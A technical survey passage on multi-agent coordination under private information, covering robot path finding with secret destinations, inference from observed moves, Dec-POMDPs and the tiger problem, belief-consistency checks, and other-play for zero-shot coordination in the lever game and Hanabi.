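In the earlier example of two robots on four cells, C has to get from v3 to v2 and S from v1 to v3. When the destinations are common knowledge, C steps aside into v4 and they finish in five moves.

Now suppose that C's possible destinations are v1 and v2, and S's are v3 and v4. C can no longer rely on the five-move plan, because S might be going to v4, the cell where C would be standing.

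The robots need a stepping stone, but C has none, because stopping on v2 would cut S off from either v3 or v4. S has a stepping stone only when C is on v1. S can then reach both v3 and v4, and afterwards C can stay on v1 or move to v2.

The fastest way to get C to v1 is for S to go first and step aside into v4. This seven-move plan was the longer option when the robots knew each other's destinations. S now makes an announcement when it reaches v3, and C then moves to v2 and makes its own announcement.

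If C went first and stepped into v4, S could go to v3 and announce, and the robots would finish in five moves. But if S were going to v4, C would have to leave v4 and move to v1 before S could enter, which would take nine moves in total. A robot that minimises the worst case therefore chooses seven moves, and Bolander and colleagues conclude that S has to move first.

In the seven-move plan, C passes through its destination, v2, on the way to v1. If robots had to stop and announce as soon as they reached their destinations, C would stay on v2, S would be stuck on v4, and the task would have no solution.

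### Solvable for one robot but not for another

Robots with different information can disagree about whether a task is solvable. For example, a corridor has five cells, v1 to v5, and a sixth cell, v6, connected to the middle cell, v3. Robot S is on v2 and might be going to v1 or v4. Robot C is on v4 and might be going to v2 or v5.

If S is going to v1, it can move there and announce, which leaves C free to reach v2 or v5. If S is going to v4, it has no plan. C is in the way and would first have to move, but C cannot be sure that any move will help. The same is true the other way round, so there are four cases:

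| S's destination | C's destination | Does S have a plan? | Does C have a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | v5 | Yes | Yes |
| v1 | v2 | Yes | No |
| v4 | v5 | No | Yes |
| v4 | v2 | No | No |

Nebel and colleagues call a task subjectively solvable if at least one robot has a plan that it knows will succeed. A task is objectively solvable if some plan works without anyone knowing even the first robot's destination, so that every robot can find it. The ring and the two robots on four cells are objectively solvable. The corridor is not objectively solvable for any true destinations because it has no stepping stones. If S stopped on v4, it would cut C off from v2 or v5, and if C stopped on v2, it would cut S off from v1 or v4.

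In the first row of the table, both robots have a plan although the task is not objectively solvable. Each robot plans to go to its own destination and announce, which it can do only because it knows where that destination is. In a version by Nebel and colleagues, a third robot, T, lacks such knowledge and cannot find a plan until one of the others has announced.

### Which robots always arrive

As with known destinations, lazy robots can deadlock, while eager robots avoid deadlock but may keep moving forever. Restricting eager robots to optimal plans prevents this when destinations are common knowledge, but not when they are private, even if the task is objectively solvable.

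Nebel and colleagues show this with two agents. Agent 1 starts on v1 and is going to v3, but might be going to v9. Agent 2 starts on v6 and is going to v4, but might be going to v2. The map is as follows:

- v7 is next to both v5 and v6, and a longer path of three steps also joins v5 and v6.
- v1 and v4 are next to v5.
- v2 is next to v6, and v3 is next to v2.
- A path of six steps joins v1 and v2.
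- v9 is seven steps from v7, in a direction of its own.

An agent that plans to go straight to its destination counts its own trip exactly, but has to count its teammate's trip to the farthest place on the teammate's list. From v6, for example, agent 2 needs three moves and an announcement to finish at v4. Agent 1 might then need nine moves and an announcement to finish at v9, so the cost is 14. The agents can repeat these four moves forever:

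| Agent 1 on | Agent 2 on | Next move | Why the move is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | v6 | Agent 2 to v7 | It is on the way to v4, and no plan costs less than 14 |
| v1 | v7 | Agent 1 to v5 | Agent 2 has left v6, which opens a six-step route to v3, for a cost of 10 |
| v5 | v7 | Agent 2 to v6 | Agent 1 blocks the way to v4, and no plan costs less than making room, at 14 |
| v5 | v6 | Agent 1 to v1 | Agent 2 blocks the short routes to v3, and the remaining route leads back through v1, for a cost of 13 |

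Each agent chooses a plan that is optimal by its own calculation but undoes the other's progress. When an agent replans, its new plan can be worse than its previous one, because the agents know different things and each starts from a position the other has created.

Conservative eager robots, which keep all the moves made so far as the beginning of any new plan, always reach their destinations if the task is solvable for at least one of them. Nebel and colleagues had to adjust the rule for tasks like the corridor. Suppose S is going to v1 and moves there. C now needs a plan that begins with S's move, but no such plan is certain to succeed for a robot that doesn't know S's destination, so C has no plan until S announces. From then on, the robots plan as if they had known S's destination from the start, so C can find a plan again. The robots may still make exponentially many moves.

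Robots that are eager, conservative and optimal always succeed within a number of moves polynomial in the size of the map. Once one robot has moved, the others have to find plans that begin with its move, so they have to plan from its point of view. That robot doesn't know the others' destinations, so they have to ignore what they know about themselves, which gives them all the same information and the same lowest cost. Replanning never increases this cost, because each robot can always continue the acting robot's plan.

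In the looping example, this rule changes the fourth move. Agent 1 cannot return to v1 because that would recreate the starting position, so it waits for agent 2 to step from v6 onto the three-step path. Agent 1 can then reach both v3 and v9.

The robots need common knowledge only of the map, the positions and the lists. As with known destinations, they don't have to know one another's rules.

### How hard the planning becomes

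When destinations are common knowledge, deciding whether there is a plan with at most $k$ moves is NP-complete. With private destinations, deciding whether there is a branching plan with a cost of at most $k$ is PSPACE-complete, which researchers generally believe is harder.

Nebel and colleagues prove this by turning logical formulas of the form "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for every $x_3$…", followed by a list of conditions, into path-finding tasks. Each variable becomes a robot that has to park on one of two cells, which stand for "true" and "false". For a "for every" variable, both cells are possible destinations of the robot, so the plan has to work for either. For a "there is" variable, the robot's destination is elsewhere and known to all, but another robot is standing on it, so the planner can choose which of the two cells the robot waits on. More robots represent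 the conditions, and each has a short route only if the variable robots have left the cell it needs free. The robots have a short enough plan exactly when the formula is true.

This construction needs many robots. A formula with three variables and two conditions already takes twelve. For a fixed number of robots $c$ on a map with $n$ cells, an algorithm can find the cost of the best plan in time

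$$O(n^{c^2+c}).$$

The algorithm checks every arrangement of the robots to find the stepping stones, counts the moves needed to reach each one, and then does the same for the team that remains after one robot has made its announcement. Its worst-case running time is $O(n^6)$ for two robots and $O(n^{12})$ for three. Nebel and colleagues expect much shorter times in practice for two robots in a simple environment. They also suspect, but have not proved, that deciding whether any plan exists, however many moves it takes, is PSPACE-complete.

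### Working out destinations from moves

In the last row of the corridor table, S's goal is v4, C's goal is v2, and neither agent has a plan. Two people would probably solve this easily, because one would step aside into v6 and the other would understand why.

In *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty*, Nebel lets robots reason by forward induction, a game theory term for explaining a player's past moves by assuming that they were rational. If C sees S move from v2 through v3 to v6, it can conclude that S is not going to v1, because S could have gone there directly and announced. S must therefore be going to v4. C can now move to v2 and announce without cutting S off from v4, and S then goes there.

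An explanation like this can be wrong, and a wrong one could make a solvable task unsolvable. Nebel therefore allows robots to rule out a destination only under a strict condition. For each destination $v$ on the moving robot's list, let $\pi'_v$ be the shortest plan that starts with the observed moves, and let $\pi_v$ be the shortest plan in which the same robot starts differently. The others rule out $v$ only if

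$$|\pi_v| < |\pi'_v|,$$

where a plan that doesn't exist counts as infinitely long. Applied to S's move to v6, with announcements included, the rule gives:

| S's possible destination | Shortest plan that starts with the move to v6 | Shortest plan in which S starts differently | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 9 actions | 5 actions | Ruled out |
| v4 | 8 actions | None | Still possible |

All the robots see the move and can do the same calculation, so it becomes common knowledge that S is going to v4. They can then remove v1 from S's list and plan with the shorter list.

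Sometimes a robot would have to signal by doing nothing. Suppose C starts on v6 instead. If it were going to v5, it would move there and announce, so it could show that it is going to v2 by staying put. But the robots have no fixed turns, so nobody can tell that C has decided not to move. Nebel suggests adding a visible "wait" action with a cost, or letting the robot step away and come back. In a larger example, one of three robots rules out two of its three possible destinations by making two suggestive moves in a row.

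Bolander and colleagues suggest that the same kind of signal could replace announcements in the two-robot example. When C has reached v1, S could wait on v4 to show that v4 is its destination, or move up to v2 to show that it is going to v3.

### What all the robots then have to know

Inference from moves requires the robots to know more about one another. S's plan works only if C draws the conclusion S expects. If C doesn't, S waits on v6 for C to move while C still has no plan, and they deadlock.

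C can also infer the wrong goal for S. Suppose S is going to v1 but steps aside into v6 first because its designer programmed it to be polite. C concludes that S is going to v4, moves to v2 and announces. C is then not allowed to move again, and S can't get past it to v1. A robot that doesn't always choose shortest plans can therefore cause a failure if its teammate assumes that it does. The earlier guarantees did not depend on this assumption.

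In the table, S has an eight-action plan through v6, but only if C will understand the move. When C does the calculation, it assumes that S expects it to understand. S has to expect C to assume this, and so on. Nebel concludes that all the agents have to use the same level of reasoning. In practice, the designer has to make their planning behaviour common knowledge. This was not necessary for optimally eager robots with known destinations.

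*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) analyses a similar situation in a cooperative card game. Player a gives player c a hint about c's card. If player b knows a's strategy, she can infer from the hint that she herself has a card of rank 1, and play it. For the hint to be a safe choice, a must also know that b will draw this conclusion.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* that language-model agents often fail to coordinate when they misjudge how deeply a partner reasons. They built agents of three orders. An order-0 agent does not try to predict its partner, an order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, and an order-2 agent assumes its partner is order 1.

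In one test, two agents repeatedly chose between two options and scored only when their choices differed. Each pair started with matching choices and remembered only the previous round. Pairs whose orders differed by one got the maximum of 75 points, and all other pairs got 0. Two agents of order 1 failed because each expected the other to switch, so neither did. The results were similar in a narrow grid where one agent had to leave its own goal temporarily to let the other through, as C does on v2. Pairs one order apart took seven to eight steps on average, and the others nearly always failed to finish within the 30-step limit.

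The failure of agents of equal order does not contradict Nebel. An agent of order $k$ always assumes that its partner is of order $k-1$, so two agents of the same order are both wrong about each other. Nebel's robots reason by the same rule, but they also need to be right about each other, so the rule takes into account that the others use it.

Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It predicts the partner's next action under each of the three orders and relies on the order that has been most accurate so far. With partners of fixed order, it scored between 70 and 75 points in the same game. Two of these adaptive agents scored 0 with each other because both kept adjusting in step. A version that chose each prediction with probability proportional to its past accuracy averaged about 68 points with a copy of itself. Depth of reasoning mattered less when there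 were three options and the models' answers were more random.

### Estimating a teammate's goal

Nebel's rule either keeps a destination or removes it for good, so a teammate who sometimes makes mistakes calls for probabilities instead. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) use probabilities in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, where a robot and a person build a structure of coloured pieces together. They see the structure from different sides, and each has a private picture of how it should look from their own side.

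The robot has a list of four pictures that the person might have, and starts by giving each a probability of one quarter. For each picture $g$, a language model predicts what the person would do if it were the true one and compares this with what the person did. The comparison gives an estimate of $q(e \mid g)$, the probability of the observed behaviour $e$ if the picture is $g$. Bayes' rule then turns the old probability $b(g)$ into the new one:

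$$b'(g) = \frac{q(e \mid g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{h} q(e \mid h)\, b(h)}$$

An odd move by the person lowers the probability the robot assigns to the true picture but doesn't exclude it, and later moves can correct the estimate. The person doesn't have to choose the best move, or know that the robot is drawing conclusions. But the true picture has to be on the robot's list, and the language model's predictions of how people behave have to be roughly right. The person and the robot both see the structure, the moves and the messages, so these are common knowledge, as the robots' positions are in path finding.

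Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They averaged 5.2 steps with the full version and 6.4 with an otherwise identical version that did not estimate the person's picture. With the third, trained by reinforcement learning, they averaged 10.2 steps, but four of the five gave up in frustration, so this average mostly reflects unfinished attempts. The difference between the first two versions is too small to show much with so few people.

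*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) compares ways for language-model agents to take a partner into account in physical tasks. The agents coordinated better when they could react to shared information, especially about the partner's current state. Explicitly predicting the partner's next action did not reliably improve on this.

Other recent systems make different assumptions about what a teammate's actions reveal. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) points out that some earlier methods work only if the agents have identical goals or their actions give their goals away. Its agents track a teammate's beliefs separately from their own, and they cooperated more effectively than agents that did not model their teammates' beliefs. In *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026), an observer knows neither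 the agents' goals nor which agents are working together. It scores combinations of candidate teams and goals by how well they predict the actions it has seen.

*ToM2Vec* (2026) trains a language-model agent to predict its partner's hidden states, the values the partner's neural network computes internally, from the agent's own point of view and without an explicit list of goals. The prediction is meant to cover several possible goals at once, so the agent can consider alternatives before acting. The agent and its partner must be the same model during training, because otherwise their hidden states would not be comparable.

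## A common starting belief, and what happens when beliefs diverge

Probabilities can describe a team's uncertainty about its whole task, not only about a teammate's goal. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which a belief is a probability distribution over possible states of the world.

### The model and the tiger problem

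A Dec-POMDP, as Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, define it, has these parts:

- a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions and observations for each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions
- the probability of each combination of observations, given the new state and everyone's actions
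- a reward that the whole team receives at each step
- a starting belief $b^0$
- a horizon $h$, the number of steps

At every step, each agent acts and then receives its own observation, which the others don't see. An agent's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might have received. A joint policy contains one policy per agent, and the planner looks for the joint policy with the highest average total reward.

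The usual small example has two agents in front of two doors. A tiger is behind one door and treasure is behind the other, with equal probability. Each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the left or on the right, and each independently has a 15% chance of hearing it on the wrong side. Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, lists the rewards:

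| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

When anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the task continues.

### Acting on different observations

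With three steps, the best joint policy is for both agents to listen twice. An agent that has heard the tiger on the same side both times then opens the other door, and an agent that has heard it once on each side listens again. The third step turns out as follows:

| Third step | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 52.2% | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 36.8% | 9 |
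| Both listen | 6.5% | −2 |
| They open different doors | 3.3% | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 1.1% | −101 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.05% | −50 |

The average is 9.2, or 5.2 after subtracting the cost of listening twice.

The agents coordinate fairly well here even though neither knows what the other heard. Suppose agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left twice. It can calculate that the tiger is on the left with probability 97%, and that agent 2 will open the right door with probability 70%, listen with probability 25.5% and open the left door with probability 4.4%. Given these probabilities, opening the right door has an expected value of 11.1 and listening has an expected value of 3.7.

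This calculation uses three things that are assumed to be common knowledge. Agent 1 uses the starting belief to get from two sounds to 97%, the model to find how often agent 2 mishears, and the joint policy to find what agent 2 does after each pair of sounds. A central computer could again do this work for the team, but agents that each compute the joint policy for themselves need all three.

Agents also have to arrive at the same joint policy, and knowing that everyone's policy is optimal doesn't guarantee that they will. *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems* (Nayyar and Teneketzis, 2019) illustrates this with a coin that gives 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees the coin and picks 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees only agent 1's pick and has to name the sum of the two numbers. In one perfect joint policy, agent 1 copies the coin and agent 2 doubles what it sees. In another, agent 1 picks the opposite of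 the coin and agent 2 always answers 1. If agent 1 follows either policy and agent 2 follows the other, the answer is always off by one.

A difference in starting beliefs can do more damage. In a one-step version of the tiger problem, an agent that starts out 90% sure the tiger is on the left will open the right door, expecting its teammate to do the same. If the teammate starts out 90% sure of the opposite, they open different doors and lose 100. Roth notes that most Dec-POMDP algorithms start from a single known distribution, and describes one that computes policies for any starting belief, though a team using it still has to know which starting belief to look up.

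### Why the best joint policy is hard to find

An agent with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations has

$$|A|^{\frac{|O|^h-1}{|O|-1}}$$

policies for $h$ steps, because it needs an action for every sequence of observations. In the tiger problem, this grows very quickly:

| Steps | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | about 200 trillion |

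A single agent with an incomplete view can avoid most of this work. Its belief summarises everything it has observed, so it can plan backwards from the last step and find the best action for each belief. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain that a member of a team can't do the same because the expected result of its action depends on the others' policies, including how they acted earlier. The planner therefore can't optimise one agent's action at one step in isolation.

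*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that decentralized control is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. No algorithm can solve every such task in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. The single-agent version is PSPACE-complete and probably much easier.

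Their proof uses a puzzle about tiling a large square board when only certain types of tile may lie next to each other. The corresponding Dec-POMDP picks two positions on the board at random and shows one to each agent, which then names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, if the positions are neighbours but the tiles don't fit, or if the tile in the top left corner is wrong. An agent doesn't know which position its teammate has, so its answer has to fit every answer the teammate might give. The agents are certain to lose no points only if their policies describe one correct tiling of the whole board. An agent that saw both positions could pick two tiles that fit each other and ignore the rest of the board.

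The problem is therefore hard because the agents observe different things, even though the starting belief and the model are common knowledge. Finding a policy within a fixed distance of the best is also NEXP-complete. Many tasks are much easier than this worst case, and Oliehoek and colleagues solve some of them exactly by grouping observation histories that an agent can safely treat alike.

### A coordinator who sees only what everyone sees

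Agents often have some observations in common. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses these to turn the team's problem into a problem for one decision-maker, an imagined coordinator who sees only the shared observations. Because the best action may depend on private observations, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription rather than an action. A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to each private observation the agent might have.

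The team doesn't need a real coordinator. Each agent sees everything the coordinator would see, so it can work out both prescriptions and apply its own. The prescriptions are common knowledge, although the resulting actions may not be.

In the smallest example from Nayyar and colleagues, two agents share one observation, each also has one private observation, and every observation and action has two possible values. Each agent can see four combinations of observations and has two actions, so it has $2^4 = 16$ policies, and the pair has $16^2 = 256$. The coordinator handles each value of the shared observation separately. For a given value, only the private observation varies, so each agent has $2^2 = 4$ possible prescriptions and the pair has 16. The coordinator compares $16 + 16 = 32$ pairs of prescriptions in total and still finds the best policy.

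The tiger problem shows how the method works over time. Suppose each agent sends the other every sound it hears, but each message takes one step to arrive. After listening twice, both agents know both of the first sounds, and each also knows its own second sound. The coordinator's problem at the third step depends on the first two sounds. If both agents heard the tiger on the left, the shared belief is 97% left. If they heard it on different sides, it is 50%. The most relevant pairs of prescriptions have these average rewards:

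| Prescription for both agents | First sounds both left | First sounds differ |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | −2 | −2 |
| Open the right door | 17.9 | −15 |
| Open the right door if the second sound was on the left, otherwise listen | 15.3 | −5.8 |
| Open the door opposite the second sound | −12.2 | −12.2 |

If both first sounds were on the left, the coordinator tells both agents to open the right door whatever they heard second. An agent that ignores its second sound gives up some information, but its teammate can then be sure what it will do. If the first sounds differ, the coordinator tells both to listen. The third step is worth 12.8 on average, compared with 9.2 when the agents share nothing and 17.0 when they share every sound at once.

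For this step, the coordinator compares 81 pairs of prescriptions for each of the four combinations of first sounds, or 324 in total. A direct search would have to give each agent an action for each of eight situations, so there would be $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, joint rules.

In a longer task, the coordinator keeps a belief about both the state and the agents' private observations. Because it knows which prescriptions it has given, it can update this belief without knowing what any agent did in private. Nayyar and colleagues show that the coordinator's problem is a single-agent problem that the usual step-by-step method can solve. The hard part is then choosing among the prescriptions. An agent with $u$ actions and $y$ possible private histories has $u^y$ of them, so the method saves little when the agents share almost nothing and $y$ is large.

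Nayyar and Teneketzis extend the method from information that the agents explicitly share to everything they commonly know. Their example has five equally likely outcomes. Agent 1 can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and agent 2 can't tell 1 from 3 or 2 from 4. Neither agent confuses 5 with any other outcome, so it is common knowledge whether the outcome is 5. A coordinator can use this fact even though the agents never exchanged it.

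### When agents plan again from different histories

A joint policy prepared in advance covers every sequence of observations. Many robots can't prepare one for a task of realistic size, so they plan while they act, starting each time from their current belief. Most methods for this assume that all the robots have the same belief whenever they plan, which requires them to share all their data. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues, 2024) calls beliefs inconsistent if they rest on different data. In its example, two robots heading for the same point have inconsistent beliefs, so they choose different joint actions and collide.

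In an easily calculated case of the tiger problem, the agents have listened once and one step remains. Agent 1 heard the tiger on the left, and agent 2 heard it on the right. Each looks for the best joint action given its own belief, assuming its teammate has the same belief.

| Joint action | Value to agent 1 (85% left) | Value to agent 2 (85% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the right door | 9.5 | −39.5 |
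| Both open the left door | −39.5 | 9.5 |
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |

Agent 1 chooses "both open the right door", agent 2 chooses "both open the left door", and each does its part, so they open different doors and lose 100. Neither has miscalculated, and each joint action would have been reasonable if both agents had carried it out. They hear different sounds 25.5% of the time, so agents that plan like this get −12.2 on average, although each expects 9.5. Listening would have reduced their reward by only 2.

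Roth avoids such clashes by having agents plan using only what they all know. Each agent keeps a tree of all the beliefs the team might have if it pooled its observations, and chooses the joint action with the highest average value over the tree. It leaves out its own observations unless it has shared them, so all the agents have the same tree and choose the same joint action. Without messages, the agents in the tiger problem listen forever, because nothing they all know ever favours one door. The coordinator's prescriptions are less cautious because they let agents use what they heard privately in a way the others can predict.

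Kundu and colleagues let each robot plan with its own data and then check whether the other robot must have reached the same decision. The check has three steps:

1. The robot finds the joint action that is best given its own belief.
2. It lists everything the other robot might have observed and checks that the same joint action would be best for the other robot in every case.
3. It lists everything that it might itself have observed, as far as the other robot knows, and checks that the same joint action would be best in every case.

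The robots act without a message if the check succeeds, and otherwise share data and repeat the check. In the last example, it fails at the second step because agent 2 may have heard the tiger on the right. It would succeed if the agents had already shared two sounds from the left, because a further sound from the right would lower an agent's belief that the tiger is on the left from 97% to 85%, and opening the right door would still be best.

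Three steps are enough because a fourth would repeat the second. The lists in steps 2 and 3 depend only on the robots' common history, so both robots make the same comparisons and get the same result. So when the check succeeds, their choice of joint action is common knowledge, even though neither knows the other's belief. The condition is strict because a single unlikely observation that favours another action triggers a message. A relaxed version requires only some of the observations to agree and guarantees the same choice only with some probability.

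A robot can also send its preferred joint action instead of its data. In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), agents use one another's suggestions to rule out beliefs their teammates can't have. If agent 1 in the tiger problem suggests opening the right door, agent 2 can infer that agent 1 heard the tiger on the left. The method did about as well as central control on tasks where the suggestions ruled out enough beliefs.

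### Agreeing on an action and choosing the right one

Agents can agree on a joint action that none of them would have chosen with all the data. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, distinguish action consistency, where all agents choose the same joint action, from optimal action consistency, where they all choose the best joint action given everything the team has observed.

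In one example, two agents search a grid for fires. Each has observed that its own cell is probably empty but hasn't told the other. Because each is still unsure about the other's cell, both choose the joint action in which they swap places. They agree, but they would learn more by going down to a third cell. If they pooled their data, they would see that both their cells are probably empty and that the third is the most uncertain.

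The simulations of Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman include a similar situation that is small enough to calculate. Two agents stand in the top left corner of a grid of four cells. Each has privately observed the cell to the right with a sensor that is correct 75% of the time, and each can now move right or down to observe another cell. Suppose the initial chance of fire was 50% in the cell to the right and 85% in the cell below. The table gives the average information the agents would gain in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss.

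| Observations of the right-hand cell | Chance of fire there | Both go right | One goes each way | Both go down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "empty" | 25% | 0.258 | 0.242 | 0.182 |
| Two "empty" | 10% | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.182 |
| One "empty", one "fire" | 50% | 0.332 | 0.287 | 0.182 |

An agent that plans with its own belief prefers that both go right whether it has seen "empty" or "fire", because a 25% chance of fire is as uncertain as a 75% chance. The agents therefore always agree, and Kundu and colleagues' check succeeds. But if both saw the same thing, which happens 62.5% of the time, going down would have been better.

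Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman have each agent consider what the whole team might have observed. Agent 1, which has seen "empty", reasons as follows:

1. Agent 2 also saw "empty" with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$, in which case it is best for both to go down. Otherwise, it is best for both to go right.
2. The joint action most likely to be best is therefore that both go down, with a probability of 62.5%.
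3. If this probability is above a threshold $1-\epsilon$, agent 1 selects the action. If it isn't, agent 1 communicates.
4. Agent 1 then repeats the calculation for everything agent 2 might have seen. An agent 2 that saw "fire" would also think it 62.5% likely that both saw the same, so it would choose to go down too.

With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the threshold is 60% and both agents go down without a message. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the threshold is 70% and they communicate first. When $\epsilon = 0.4$, they are certain to agree and 62.5% likely to be right. Agents that plan with their own beliefs are also certain to agree, but they are only 37.5% likely to be right.

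In general, the method multiplies the probability that the action is best by the probability that the other agent will choose it. The product is exact here because the agents are certain to agree. Otherwise, both probabilities depend on what the other agent saw, so the events may not be independent and the product is only an approximation.

Agents that have settled on a good action may still benefit from sharing data, because otherwise each will interpret the result using only what it has seen. The method therefore estimates the gap between the reward calculated with the team's full data and that calculated with the agent's own data. In the experiments, agents shared their data when this gap exceeded a second threshold, $\delta$.

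### What the experiments found

In 25 runs on the four-cell grid, both agents had privately seen "empty" in the right-hand cell. The reward was the negative of the remaining uncertainty, so values closer to zero are better. Agents that planned with their own beliefs both went right and scored −1.37 on the team's pooled data. With the new method ($\epsilon = 0.3$), both went down and scored −1.31, the same as agents that shared everything. When scored on what each agent knew by itself, the new method did no better (about −1.55 against −1.54) until the agents also shared their data, which raised the score to about −1.36.

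The larger test had 16 cells, two private observations per agent, four rounds of planning and 75 runs. The relaxed version of the earlier check and the new method both used $\epsilon = 0.8$.

| Method | Rounds in which the agents disagreed | Communication | Score on each agent's own data | Score on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0% | 100% | −7.44, −7.44 | −7.44 |
| Never share | 50% | 0% | −7.95, −8.18 | −7.57 |
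| Relaxed check of Kundu and colleagues | 25% | 12.5% | −7.89, −7.93 | −7.55 |
| New method, $\delta = 0.1$ | 25% | 12.5% | −7.89, −8.08 | −7.45 |
| New method, $\delta = 0.05$ | 25% | 62.5% | −7.76, −7.81 | −7.42 |

A little communication halved the number of disagreements, and the new method nearly matched full sharing on pooled data. But scores within each method varied by about 0.4 to 0.5, several times the differences between methods. The guarantee was also weak at $\epsilon = 0.8$, where an agent acts on any joint action it thinks is more than 20% likely to be best. The agents still disagreed in a quarter of the rounds.

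The method works only for two agents. Each agent has to consider everything the other may have seen and, for each case, everything the other may think the first agent has seen. With two private yes-or-no observations each, there are $4 \times 4 = 16$ combined histories, and with ten there are more than a million. A third agent would add another set of histories, and each agent would also have to predict how its two teammates see each other. The agents choose a fixed sequence of actions, not a policy that responds to later observations, and replan only after carrying out part of it.

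### What the agents still have to have in common

Agents with inconsistent beliefs can do these calculations only because they have so much other knowledge in common. They have the same starting belief $b^0$, and each knows the other's sensors, possible observations and possible actions. Each knows where the other is and what it has done, so only observations can be private. They agree on which observations they have already shared, because every message arrives immediately and without errors. They value outcomes in the same way and, in the work of Kundu and colleagues, break ties by the same rule.

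The agents must also choose actions using the same method and the same $\epsilon$. In the calculated example, an agent that plans with its own belief always goes right, and an agent that uses the new method with $\epsilon = 0.4$ always goes down. A team with one agent of each kind would always split up, which is never the best choice in the table.

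## Teammates who were trained separately

The agents in the tiger problem can agree on a joint policy by all doing the same calculation. Many teams instead learn their policies by reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and come to favour those that earn more reward. They usually learn through self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself. If one copy develops a habit, the others adapt to it. By the end of training, each agent's policy fits the others' as if the joint policy were common knowledge.

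This breaks down when an agent meets a partner from another training run. Suppose two robots that meet head-on can avoid a crash if both swerve left or both swerve right. Each training run settles on a side by chance, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Researchers measure this problem with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate runs. Let $J(\pi_1,\rho_2)$ be the average total reward when agent 1 follows its part of joint policy $\pi$ and agent 2 follows its part of joint policy $\rho$. The cross-play score of the two joint policies is

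$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi,\rho)=\tfrac12\big[J(\pi_1,\rho_2)+J(\rho_1,\pi_2)\big],$$

while the self-play score of $\pi$ is $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. A large gap between the scores means that the agents rely on conventions that only their own training run shares.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask which training method independent designers should agree on if their agents will have to work together without joint practice, a problem called zero-shot coordination. The training method and the task, a Dec-POMDP, are common knowledge. The designers do not share names for states and actions, so one designer's "lever 3" may be another's "lever 7".

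### The lever game

Hu and colleagues give an example in which two agents each choose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same lever, the team receives that lever's payoff, and otherwise it receives nothing. The payoff is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, so two agents from the same run earn 1.0 every time. Agents from different runs choose the same lever only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. With an unknown partner who reasons in the same way, the best choice is the 0.9 lever, which self-play never chooses. Both agents can identify it because no other lever has its payoff. If all ten levers paid 1.0, none would stand out, and agents trained separately could not average more than 0.1.

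### Other-play

Hu and colleagues designed other-play to make training find choices like the 0.9 lever. It uses the symmetries of a task, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the task unchanged. Swapping two levers that both pay 1.0 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Training works as follows:

1. The designer lists the symmetries of the task, $\Phi$.
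2. At the start of each training game, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent and relabels the game accordingly.
3. The agents play with copies of the same policy, but each sees and acts through its own labels.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the reward as usual.

The policy therefore maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2)),$$

where $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, always choosing one particular 1.0 lever earns only 0.11, because the partner's copy may end up on any of the nine. The 0.9 lever keeps its place under every relabelling and earns 0.9.

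The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They must play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25, and can spend a limited supply of tokens on hints about a partner's cards. Self-play teams give these hints private meanings. In one pair of agents from different runs, one agent hinted at a colour to make its partner discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second. Other-play prevents such codes by shuffling the colours separately for each agent.

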